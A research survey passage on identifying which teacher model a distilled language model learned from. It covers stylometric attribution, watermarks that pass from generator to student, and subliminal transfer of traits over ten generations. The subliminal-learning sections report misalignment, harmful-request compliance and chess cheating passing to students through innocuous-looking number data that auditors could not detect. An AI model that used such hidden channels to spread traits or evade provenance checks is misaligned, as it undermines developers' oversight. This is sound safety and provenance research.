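The tests of DistillDetect and the original templates mostly used students straight after distillation, but developers often train a model further before releasing it. To find out whether the teacher was still identifiable after further training, Jang and colleagues tested twelve descendants of two R1 students, which DeepSeek had built from Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Other groups had trained these students further and released the resulting models. The tests used two sets of mathematics prompts (OpenMathInstruct and s1) and two of general conversation (OASST1 and Dolly), with ten candidates in each pool. The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each method assigned to R1.

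| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech templates | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, reference already distilled | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

SCOUT was right for all twelve on all four prompt sets. It did not always name R1, since it chose another candidate for both of the Qwen models from before distillation. However, the mathematics test seems to have been fairly easy. When Jang and colleagues asked two language models to pick the most similar writing style, the models got 11 or 12 right on the mathematics prompts, but at most one on the conversation prompts.

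SCOUT's advantage is mainly in conversation, where its result depends on the share of patterns it filters out. On OASST1, it assigned all twelve descendants to R1 when it dropped 10 or 15 percent of patterns, but only one when it dropped none or 25 percent. On mathematics, it assigned all twelve to R1 at every setting from zero to 50 percent. The 10 to 15 percent range also worked well in separate experiments with controlled students, so the OASST1 result is less likely to come from a lucky choice of setting. But the twelve descendants share one teacher and two immediate ancestors, so they are weaker evidence than twelve unrelated models would be.

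### How the reference checkpoint determines which hop is visible

DistillDetect's results on mathematics fell from 12 to 3 when the reference checkpoint was one of R1's students instead of the Qwen model before it. The scoring formula explains why. Call the Qwen model S0, R1's student S1 and the later descendant S2. For any text y,

ℓ_S0(y) − ℓ_S2(y) = [ℓ_S0(y) − ℓ_S1(y)] + [ℓ_S1(y) − ℓ_S2(y)]

The left side is the score with S0 as the reference. The first bracket is the change from distillation, and the second is the change from all later training. With S1 as the reference, the score contains only the second bracket, so what the model learned from R1 cancels out. Two of the twelve descendants trained on more R1 text after S1, which may explain some of the three that DistillDetect still got right.

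An auditor with a full set of checkpoints can use this to find when a teacher influenced the student. If a candidate scores highly with S0 as the reference but not with S1, the student probably learned from it between those two checkpoints. The method may fail if a checkpoint's history is unknown. A developer may describe a model as a base model when its training data already included text from the suspected teacher, and using that model as the reference could hide the teacher's link to the student.

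Apart from distillation, the reference checkpoint should also have had similar training to the student. Rawat and colleagues tested this with students built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. When GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher, DistillDetect identified it every time with either of two instruction-tuned Llama models as the reference, but never with the versions that lacked instruction tuning. With those versions, the score presumably mixed the effects of distillation with those of instruction tuning. When Llama-3.3-70B was the teacher, all four references worked.

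### Persistence through weight links

Ten of the twelve descendants had no new teacher because their further training was reinforcement learning or self-play, in which a model learns by playing games against itself. The other two trained on more R1 responses. All twelve started from the weights of one of R1's students, so for most of them the lineage is a single data link from R1 followed by a weight link. The experiment is good evidence that a teacher's style can persist through a weight link when later training doesn't introduce another model's writing, but it provides little evidence about a second data link.

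Reinforcement learning may change style especially little because the model trains on its own responses, which already have the teacher's habits. Jang and colleagues found that the teacher's style also persisted in 13 other sequences of public checkpoints, which covered five different teachers. They measured how much closer each checkpoint was to its known teacher than to the rest of the pool, relative to the checkpoint from before distillation. This margin was positive straight after distillation and at all 21 later checkpoints, on both mathematics prompt sets. However, it didn't grow steadily. Seven of the twelve R1 descendants had a larger margin than their immediate ancestor on one prompt set, and three did on the other.

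A model can also show traces of two teachers. The instruction data for Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked words, included responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on that data moved the model closer to both, and four later versions remained closer to both than the original had been. SCOUT's verdict includes only one candidate, so an auditor who relied on it alone would miss the other teacher.

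### Missing teachers and close relatives

The true teacher may not be in the candidate pool, so a method must be able to abstain. SCOUT abstains when the gap between the best and second-best candidates is below a threshold. Jang and colleagues tested this on 19 mathematics students and 19 conversation students straight after distillation, choosing the threshold without using students built from the same starting model. SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students when the teacher was in the pool, and abstained for every student when it was removed.

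The threshold was less dependable when Jang and colleagues set it without using any of the teacher's students. SCOUT still accepted no wrong teacher, but its correct decisions on individual prompt sets in mathematics fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76. SCOUT could not abstain in the test on the twelve R1 descendants, so that test doesn't show how often SCOUT would accept a wrong teacher for a model with a long training history.

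Attribution can also fail when the candidate pool contains close relatives of the teacher. Jang and colleagues tested the same seven R1 students as Rawat and colleagues, first against the original ten candidates and then with the other six students added to the pool. SCOUT chose R1 for all seven in the first test but for only one in the second. The other methods that used only current outputs also fell to one. DistillDetect, which used each student's checkpoint from before distillation, still chose R1 for six.

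Calibration may contribute to this drop. Adding models that write like R1 lowers the average distance to R1's profile, so the student's closeness to R1 stands out less. But SCOUT also picked R1 only once when using uncalibrated distances, so the main reason is probably that students of the same teacher resemble each other more than they resemble the teacher.

SCOUT's calibration applies the same correction for a given candidate to every student, so it can remove a candidate's tendency to resemble all students but not a resemblance specific to one student and one candidate. For example, a student and a candidate that both started from Qwen's weights might produce similar outputs for that reason alone. Jang and colleagues prove that no correction that depends only on the candidate can remove such a resemblance in general.

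For models with long lineages, close relatives are likely to be common in any realistic pool of candidate teachers. The most defensible finding may then be "R1 or a model trained on its outputs". Leaving the relatives out of the pool would make the answer look more exact without making it more certain. Rawat and colleagues faced a related problem in their case studies of QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, where the candidates may have been trained on one another's outputs.

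### Why failing to detect a teacher does not rule it out

Later fine-tuning on another model's responses can hide an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues took 18 students, each trained on one teacher, and trained separate copies of each on two other teachers, making 36 new models. SCOUT identified the second teacher for all 36. It still identified the original teacher for 18 control models that had more training on that same teacher.

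To test whether the first teacher was still detectable, the researchers took a separate set of 18 models, removed the second teacher from the pool, and ran SCOUT again. It named the first teacher for six of the 18, exactly the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. Using a checkpoint from before both rounds did not fully solve the problem either, since DistillDetect named the second teacher for 14 of the 18 models. This is consistent with its scoring formula, which adds the effects of both rounds together and can't separate them.

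Jang and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to every method using only outputs. Suppose a model has one of two possible training histories, each equally likely. An auditor who sees only its responses can be right with probability at most

(1 + V) / 2

where V is the total variation distance between the responses that the two histories would produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of response have exactly the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If V is 0.2, even a perfect method would be right at most 60 percent of the time, and if V is 0 it could do no better than a coin toss. The reasoning resembles Chang and Zhu's argument about missing records, because two histories that leave the same evidence must get the same answer.

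The formula doesn't give the size of V for real models, and the experiments don't show that the first teacher's influence had disappeared. Another method might find it, or the student might have kept skills or opinions from the first teacher while changing its style. So if SCOUT abstains or identifies a different model, that is weak evidence that a suspected teacher was never used. Training records would be much stronger evidence.

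### A student of a student

None of these experiments cleanly tests the case that matters most for a chain, in which A's outputs train B, B's outputs train C, and C starts from weights that had no contact with A. The closest cases are two checkpoint sequences that Jang and colleagues examined. Sky-T1 7B learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained on a mixture of QwQ's responses and its own. It remained closer to QwQ than it had been before distillation, but some of the new training text came directly from QwQ. A version of Dream-7B called dParallel trained on its own outputs and stayed closer to both of its teachers than the original model had been, but it also continued from its own weights, so the teachers' habits could have persisted without passing through the new training text.

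B probably copies some of A's habits and keeps some of its own, so C should resemble B more than A. If B is in the pool, the methods would most likely name B, which is correct for the last hop but misses A. If B is missing, they might name A, name another of A's students, or abstain. An earlier checkpoint of C probably wouldn't help much in separating A from B, because A's influence on B happened in a different model. Paraphrasing raises a similar question even within one hop, and Rawat and colleagues leave open whether their method would name the original writer or the rewriter.

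Someone could test the guess with fairly little computing by using the existing controlled students as generators for a new set of students. The auditor would run each method with both A and B in the pool, with only A, and with neither. Until someone does this, it is safer to treat a result from any of these methods as a claim about a direct teacher, and to investigate that teacher's own history separately.

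### Tracing individual sentences

All the methods so far produce one result for a whole model. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, assume the teacher is known and ask which of the student's sentences reflect it. They have the distilled student answer new questions and feed each answer to three models: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. Each model assigns a probability to every token, and they take the geometric mean of a sentence's token probabilities as the sentence's probability. Using a mean keeps long sentences from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

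p_T, p_S and p_D are the probabilities under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Each sentence gets the first label in the table that fits.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Shared | All three probabilities are within α of one another |
| Teacher | p_T is higher than p_S by more than β |
| Student | p_S is higher than p_T by more than β |
| Boosted | Any remaining sentence: p_T and p_S are close, but p_D differs and is usually higher |

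Suppose the distilled student writes "Wait, let me check that" with probability 0.75. If the teacher's probability is 0.70 and the original student's is 0.20, the sentence is labeled "teacher". If the teacher and the original student both have a probability of about 0.30, the label is "boosted", because distillation made the sentence more common than it was in either model. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.1 after asking ten people which differences looked negligible. They chose β to separate the labels as clearly as possible, using values between 0.1 and 0.2 in their main analyses.

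In tests of the method on two R1 students and on LIMO-v2, a model with several teachers, more than 70 percent of sentences on average were teacher or boosted sentences. The tests used competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning of an answer, where the models tended to analyze the question and plan. In the R1 students, they were also more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Boosted sentences were more common in the incorrect answers of these smaller models, so distillation probably brought out some unhelpful behavior in them.

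A teacher label is based on the difference between two probabilities, which can have causes other than inheritance. In one of the R1 students, nearly all sentences after about 4,000 tokens were labeled as teacher sentences. Liu and colleagues point out that the original student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only about that much text. Past that, it may give low probabilities to almost anything, which would make a sentence look as if it came from the teacher even if many other models would have written it.

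An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence that the labels are useful for choosing training data. When several teacher responses to the same question were available, they trained new students on the response with the most teacher sentences. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over random choice in four combinations of teacher and student. Part of the gain may have come from length, since longer responses can contain more teacher sentences. In the one combination where they tested this, average accuracy was 57.9 percent when choosing the longest response, 58.7 percent with their method, and 56.2 percent with random choice.

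Sentence labels can also provide evidence about an unknown teacher. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on one of their own R1 students, with GPT-OSS-120B in place of R1 as the teacher. With the wrong teacher, teacher sentences became the least common type and student sentences were relatively common. They compared only two candidates, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with a large pool or with several models related to R1. The method also needs token probabilities from the teacher and a copy of the original student, which rules out many commercial models.

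Suppose model B was trained on model A's outputs, and model C on B's. An auditor could measure how probable C's sentences are under A, B, and the checkpoint C started from. A sentence to which B assigns high probability but A does not would be better evidence that B was the source than one to which both assign high probability. In the second case, B may have learned to write that way from A or may have done so already, and the auditor would need B's checkpoint from before it trained on A's outputs to tell which.

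## Watermarks that pass from a generator to the models trained on its text

The methods for identifying an undocumented teacher rely on the teacher's incidental habits of style. A developer can also deliberately add a watermark to a model's text, which is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers can't see but anyone with a secret key can test for. An auditor with the key doesn't need a pool of candidate teachers and can calculate the chance of a false match.

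### How a secret key biases the choice of words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design that many later watermarks build on or are compared with. Before the model picks a token, the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, so green tokens come up more often. The split changes with the preceding token, so "mild" may be green after one word and red after another. δ makes little difference when the model is almost certain of the next token, as with "Obama" after "Barack", so the watermark is strongest in text that offers many reasonable choices.

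A detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens, and compares the count with chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. Unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. One 36-token passage in the paper had 28 green tokens when 9 would be expected by chance, for a z-score above 7. With a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000.

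### How a student picks up the watermark

A student trained on watermarked text learns to imitate the generator's word choices, including the slight preferences that the watermark key produced. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, called this effect radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and then fine-tuned an earlier Llama model on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text.

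The ordinary detector worked poorly on the student's text. In this experiment the green list depended on the two preceding tokens, and the lists for different pairs were unrelated, so the student could learn which tokens were on the green list only for pairs that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues got a much stronger signal by feeding watermarked text from the teacher into the student and scoring the student's prediction at each position. This open-weight test, which requires a copy of the student, gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5 percent of the training data was watermarked.

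The test counts each combination of preceding tokens and predicted token once. Otherwise, a phrase that the student predicted a thousand times would count as a thousand pieces of evidence, even though the key put the phrase's last word on the green list only once. The test also skips any context that has already appeared in the input, because the student could copy the watermarked word from there.

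The watermark is much easier to detect when the auditor knows what the student trained on. With 5 percent of the data watermarked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on 0.1 percent of the teacher text the auditor held, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it had trained on 10 percent of that text.

Newer watermarks often avoid favoring any token overall. In the Gumbel-max method, the key and the last few tokens determine a pseudo-random number R_v between 0 and 1 for each candidate token v. The model picks the token with the highest value of R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v. Averaged over keys, each token is still chosen with probability p_v. However, the chosen tokens have unusually high values of R, which a detector with the key can add up. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, also leaves these average probabilities unchanged.

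In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such watermarks pass to a student through reasoning. Their watermark, also called TextSeal, is a variant of Gumbel-max that alternates randomly between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, attempted 5,000 mathematics problems under each of three watermarks. They discarded wrong, unfinished and repetitive solutions, trained a Qwen2.5-3B student on the rest, and applied the open-weight test. In the table, evidence is the negative base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 10 means a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰.

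| Watermark | Solutions used for training | Average evidence in one teacher solution | Evidence in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 14.9 | 24.8 |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| SynthID | 2,408 | 14.4 | 13.5 |

All three watermarks passed to the student. TextSeal led partly because it had more training data than Gumbel-max. When the amounts were equal, Gumbel-max gave the strongest signal. The watermarks didn't noticeably reduce what the students learned. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 64.5 percent to between 75 and 80 percent, much as it did for a student trained on unmarked solutions.

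The table can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the watermark passed from teacher to student. A teacher solution averaged roughly 2,400 to 3,500 tokens, while the test of each student pooled 1.4 to 2.2 million. For Gumbel-max and SynthID, the evidence per token was therefore several hundred times weaker in the student. Evidence grows with the square of the bias, so the student's bias was roughly a twentieth of the teacher's. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because one test scored words the teacher had sampled and the other scored the student's most likely predictions.

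### Testing a student through its outputs alone

Many auditors can query a model but have no access to its weights. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test for this situation. They found that training on watermarked text shifts a student's weights in a direction specific to the key, separate from the direction in which learning the task moves them. An auditor can look for signs of this shift in the student's text:

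1. Collect the student's answers to a set of prompts, and have the teacher answer other prompts under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that nobody has used.
2. For each set of answers, calculate how the parameters of a small, fixed probe model would have to change to make those answers more probable.
3. Remove the directions of change that the answers of ordinary, unmarked models share, since these reflect the task and the format.
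4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining direction matches the student's.

If the student's text contains no information about the real key, that key is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, 50 from each of 24 starting models, and repeated this for watermarks that depended on one, two or three preceding tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the test detected 79 percent of students when the watermark depended on one token and 45 percent when it depended on three. The older method of counting favored tokens in the student's text detected 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Most of the students that the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

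Several other conditions affected the results. The following figures are for watermarks that depend on three tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent:

- **Share of watermarked data.** Detection was no better than chance when at most 10 percent of the training solutions were watermarked, but exceeded 90 percent when at least 75 percent were.
- **Sampling temperature.** The test detected 99 percent of students when the teacher had sampled at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.5, where the teacher's word choices are more predictable, it detected 51 percent.
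- **Subject of the prompts.** For students trained on mathematics, the test detected 83 percent using prompts from the same mathematics collection, 10 percent using GSM8K, and 1 percent, the chance level, using general conversation.
- **Further training.** Reinforcement learning left detection at 93 percent or higher. Fine-tuning on other, unmarked data reduced it to between 1 and 4 percent, although the open-weight test still detected at least 95 percent of those students.

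Further training matters most for a chain. After fine-tuning on unmarked data, the watermark remained in the student's weights but was very hard to find in its text. The next model in a chain gets only this text from the student, so a developer who fine-tunes a student before using it as a generator may stop the watermark from passing on. Similarly, when the teacher's solutions were rewritten before the student trained on them, the open-weight test could find the signal but the black-box test mostly could not.

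### When the student receives only scores

An ordinary text watermark can't reveal the influence of a model that only grades a student's answers, because the student doesn't train on any text from that model. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the grader's scores instead.

The student writes all the answers, and the grader returns a score from 0 to 100. The grader has secret preferences between harmless alternatives, such as concluding with "So" or "Therefore", or building up a solution from small cases instead of breaking down the full problem. If an answer would normally score at least 60, the grader adds 5 points if the answer uses the preferred alternative and subtracts 5 if it uses the other. This adjustment can't reverse the order of two answers whose original scores differ by more than 10 points, but over many rounds of reinforcement learning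 it makes the student use the preferred alternatives more often.

With four preferences at once, all nine combinations of student and grader showed an effect. Among correct answers that used one of the alternatives, the preferred one was 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points more common than in the answers of students trained with ordinary scores. To detect the watermark, Li and colleagues compared each suspect model with 100 similar models trained without it. They detected all eight watermarked models, which came from two combinations of student and grader, and flagged none of 40 unrelated models.

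Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the watermark preferences about wording and format, but 1,024 steps of it left those about solution strategies almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning designed to remove the strategy preferences reduced their effect to 1.8 points.

These preferences are ordinary traits chosen as a signature. They might survive a second hop better than a token watermark, because a preferred strategy can show up in any problem that allows it, while a token bias depends on particular preceding words. A model can also pick up such a preference more easily from another source, so the test needs a reference pool. Li and colleagues didn't train another model on their students' answers, so the advantage over a second hop is a guess.

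### Why some watermarks are lost in training

A watermark can be easy to detect in an image generator's output and still fail to reach a student model trained on that output. A diffusion model learns to make images by removing noise, and a latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found that existing watermarks did not pass between latent diffusion models, because either the compression or the noising and denoising during training erased them. Watermarks did pass between diffusion models that work directly on pixels.

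Watermarks also passed on from autoregressive image models, which generate an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. Meintz and colleagues adapted green lists to these models, but image tokens are less stable than text tokens. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) turned tokens from an image model called Infinity into an image and encoded the image again. Only about 2.4 percent of the tokens stayed the same, but 77 percent of the underlying bits did. They therefore put their watermark in the bits, and it remained detectable in the outputs of other models fine-tuned on the watermarked images, including diffusion models.

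Latent diffusion doesn't always destroy a watermark. *SERUM* (2026) introduced one that passed from one latent diffusion model to others. The detection rate was 52 to 97 percent, depending on the student and the training method, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The earlier failures therefore came from those particular watermarks. *RaMark* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that generate tables. Older watermarks made small, independent changes to individual numbers, and a retrained model didn't reproduce them.

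In all these cases, a watermark passes to the student only if the student learns it as part of the data. Text has an advantage here because the student trains on the same words the generator chose, unless someone rewrites them first.

### How much text a second hop would require

No published experiment appears to have measured a watermark after two or more hops. The teacher in the TextSeal experiment was itself a student of DeepSeek-R1, so that chain has two data links, but the researchers added the watermark only at the second. The z-score formula can at least show how quickly the problem grows. If favored tokens exceed their chance rate γ by an amount ε, the number of tokens needed for a given z-score is

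T = z²γ(1 − γ) / ε²

Suppose that half of all tokens would be favored by chance and that 60 percent of the generator's tokens are favored, an excess of 10 percentage points. A z-score of 4 then requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 400 tokens. If a third of the excess survives each hop, each generation requires nine times as much text as the one before. The last two columns show the same calculation if a twentieth survives, which is the rough estimate from the TextSeal experiment.

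| Model | Excess, keeping a third per hop | Tokens needed | Excess, keeping a twentieth per hop | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 10 points | 400 | 10 points | 400 |
| Its student | 3.3 points | 3,600 | 0.5 points | 160,000 |
| The student's student | 1.1 points | 32,400 | 0.025 points | 64 million |

An auditor could easily collect 32,400 tokens, and could collect 64 million from a model they can run. But the formula assumes that every token is independent evidence, so repeated combinations of context and token don't count. An excess of 0.025 points is also so small that a slight error in the assumed chance rate could produce it, for instance if the key happens to favor a few very common words. Comparing the real key with decoys, as in *Watermark Basins*, would guard against this. The example also assumes that every hop keeps the same fraction, which nobody has tested.

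Even a clear watermark detection wouldn't show how the watermark reached the model. Suppose model A's text is watermarked and model C shows a faint trace of A's key. C may have trained entirely on text from model B, which had trained on A's text, or a small part of C's data may have come directly from A. The strength of the trace can't distinguish these two possibilities. If B's developer also uses a watermark, a strong trace of B's key would show that C trained on B's text, but C could still have received some text directly from A.

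### Why a watermark identifies the generator and not the prompt

A generator normally uses the same key for every prompt, and the detector uses only the key and the text. If a developer tells the generator to "admit it when you are unsure" in one batch of data and to "avoid stating falsehoods" in another, both batches carry the same watermark. Finding that watermark in a student model shows that the student learned from that generator, but not which instruction produced the text.

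Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic says that its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text, and that nobody can trace the watermark to a person, organization or chat. The watermark is sparser in code and factual passages, where the model has fewer choices. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of it in place and a complete rewrite to remove it.

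Anthropic doesn't claim that the watermark passes to models trained on Claude's text. The result for SynthID in the TextSeal experiment suggests that it could, although Anthropic's version and settings may differ. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting predate the announcement, so they probably carry no watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, but access to the detector is limited to a private preview for eligible organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

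To trace individual principles, a developer could give each one its own key. If 20 principles each produced an equal share of the training data, each key would mark 5 percent of it. The auditor would test the student against all 20 keys and divide the significance threshold by 20 to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. The open-weight test has detected a watermark when 5 percent of the training data was marked, but the black-box test in *Watermark Basins* did no better than chance at that level, so the auditor would probably need the student's weights.

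A match would show that the student had trained on text written under a particular principle, not that the principle caused the behavior. It could still replace the missing "generated from" label that Chang and Zhu describe, if the developer had recorded which key belonged to which principle.

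## How much of a hidden trait survives ten generations

A watermark passes from teacher to student because a developer deliberately put it in the text, but other traits can pass in a similar way without anyone intending it. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from teacher outputs that have nothing to do with that trait.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They removed answers that weren't plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal much more often. A later version appeared in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favorite animal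 or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favorite.

Code and written-out reasoning carried traits too. Some students trained on a misaligned teacher's number lists gave harmful answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers could not reliably detect the traits in the data, either with language-model classifiers or by reading it themselves, so an auditor who searched the training file for the source would probably find nothing.

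The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano students but not those of Qwen2.5 students. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. If the student takes one small step toward matching the teacher's output on some input, its parameters change by about

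ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size and J describes how the output on that input depends on the parameters. The component of this change along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which cannot be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the two models start from different parameters, Δ no longer describes the gap between them and the argument fails. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't give the amount of a trait that passes through a full training run.

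### How much survives one hop

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this amount for a more worrying trait, willingness to comply with harmful requests. They used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Here the vector weakened the teacher's tendency to refuse. The steered teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

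τ = (S_steered − S_control) / (T_steered − T_unsteered)

where S and T are the percentages of 100 harmful requests that the student and teacher complied with. A ratio of 0 means that none of the change in the teacher reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | τ, Llama-2 | τ, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
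| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Qwen students acquired part of the trait at every strength shown, but Llama students acquired almost none until their teacher had nearly stopped refusing. The ratio therefore depends on both the model and the strength of the trait, so an auditor can't measure it once and reuse it. The result at the strongest Llama setting is less reliable because 19 percent of that teacher's outputs were garbled.

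More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls*. Training a teacher to count letters in a list of words raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 percent. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 59.8 percent, a gain about 0.48 times the teacher's. Another teacher cheated in every game of chess against a computer opponent. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

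The chess students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next tokens, not just from the tokens it chose. A training file normally contains only the chosen tokens, and some traits pass to the student only through the probabilities. When Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, its student's predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in those outputs after learning from probabilities, and none after learning from ordinary text.

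König and colleagues left open whether the effect grows or shrinks over several hops, but their table allows a rough guess. The last Qwen student complied with 60 percent of harmful requests. A steered teacher with about the same rate produced a student that complied with 25 percent, and a steered teacher with a rate close to 25 percent produced a student that complied with 12 percent. If a student behaved like a steered teacher with the same score, the rate would fall from 92 percent to 60, 25 and then 12 percent over three hops. The only experiment to follow a hidden trait for longer found much slower decay after the first hop.

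### Ten generations trained on numbers

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten hops:

1. Fine-tune a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 answers that all name the owl. This is the teacher, or generation zero.
2. Have the model continue 30,000 random number sequences.
3. Keep only the completions made of digits, spaces, commas, periods and hyphens.
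4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on every completion that passed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new model, up to generation ten.

Only the teacher was trained on text about owls. Every student started from the base model, so it could get the trait only through its training data. This separates the data link from the weight link, which the experiments on descendants of DeepSeek-R1's students could not do. Teacher and student also always shared a base model, which is the most favorable condition for subliminal learning.

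The researchers ran three such lineages and measured the trait in two ways. The behavioral measure was how often a model mentioned owls across three answers to each of 20 questions that called for choosing an animal. The original Qwen model mentioned none in 300 answers. To check that a mention indicated a preference, a human rater judged 340 answers without seeing the keyword results and agreed with those results on every answer.

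The internal measure was an activation probe. For each teacher, Vo and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of a prompt, subtracted the original model's activations on the same prompt, and averaged the differences over 20 prompts. The result is a vector pointing from the original model to the teacher. The score of a later model M on prompt q is

π(M, q) = v · [h(M, q) − h(Base, q)]

where h is the activation vector at a given layer and v is the teachers' vector, scaled to length 1. The score is the distance M has moved from the original model in the teachers' direction. At layer 24 of the model's 28, the teachers scored between 158 and 170. A student that scored 92 in the lineage of a teacher that scored 160 would have kept 0.575 of the teacher's value. For each lineage, v came from the other two lineages' teachers, so a high score couldn't simply reflect quirks of that lineage's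 own teacher.

| Lineage | Teacher's data that passed the filter | Owl mentions, generation 1 | Owl mentions, generation 10 | Probe, generation 1 | Probe, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| B | 96.5% | 58.3% | 18.3% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| C | 86.7% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Average | – | 55.6% | 21.1% | 0.75 | 0.575 |

All three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The probe columns give the layer-24 score as a fraction of the teacher's. Both measures fell most at the first hop. The rate of owl mentions fell to 0.556 of the teacher's at that hop, then retained an average of about 0.90 per hop over the next nine. If every hop had retained only 0.556, the rate at generation ten would have been 0.3 percent instead of 21.1 percent. Extrapolating from a one-hop ratio can therefore badly underestimate how much of a trait is left.

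The first hop was different because the teacher had learned from sentences about owls and its student from numbers. In every later hop, both the teacher and the student had learned from numbers. In a real chain, the corresponding hop would be when a model that got its trait from a prompt or human-written text first generates unrelated data.

### Why ten generations cannot show whether the decay stops

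From generation one onward, the probe score closely followed a power law:

π_k ∝ k^(−0.11)

where k is the generation. Each doubling of k multiplies the score by 2^(−0.11), or about 0.93, so about 7 percent is lost. Going from generation 1 to 2 costs that much in a single hop, but going from 50 to 100 spreads the same loss over fifty hops. Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to generations one to seven, and it predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three. The observed values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575.

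If the same curve continued, the probe score would still be 0.51 of the teacher's at generation 30 and 0.45 at generation 100. It would eventually approach zero, but it wouldn't fall to half its generation 10 value until about generation 5,400. A curve that levels off at, say, 0.4 would look much the same over any number of generations that someone could practically run.

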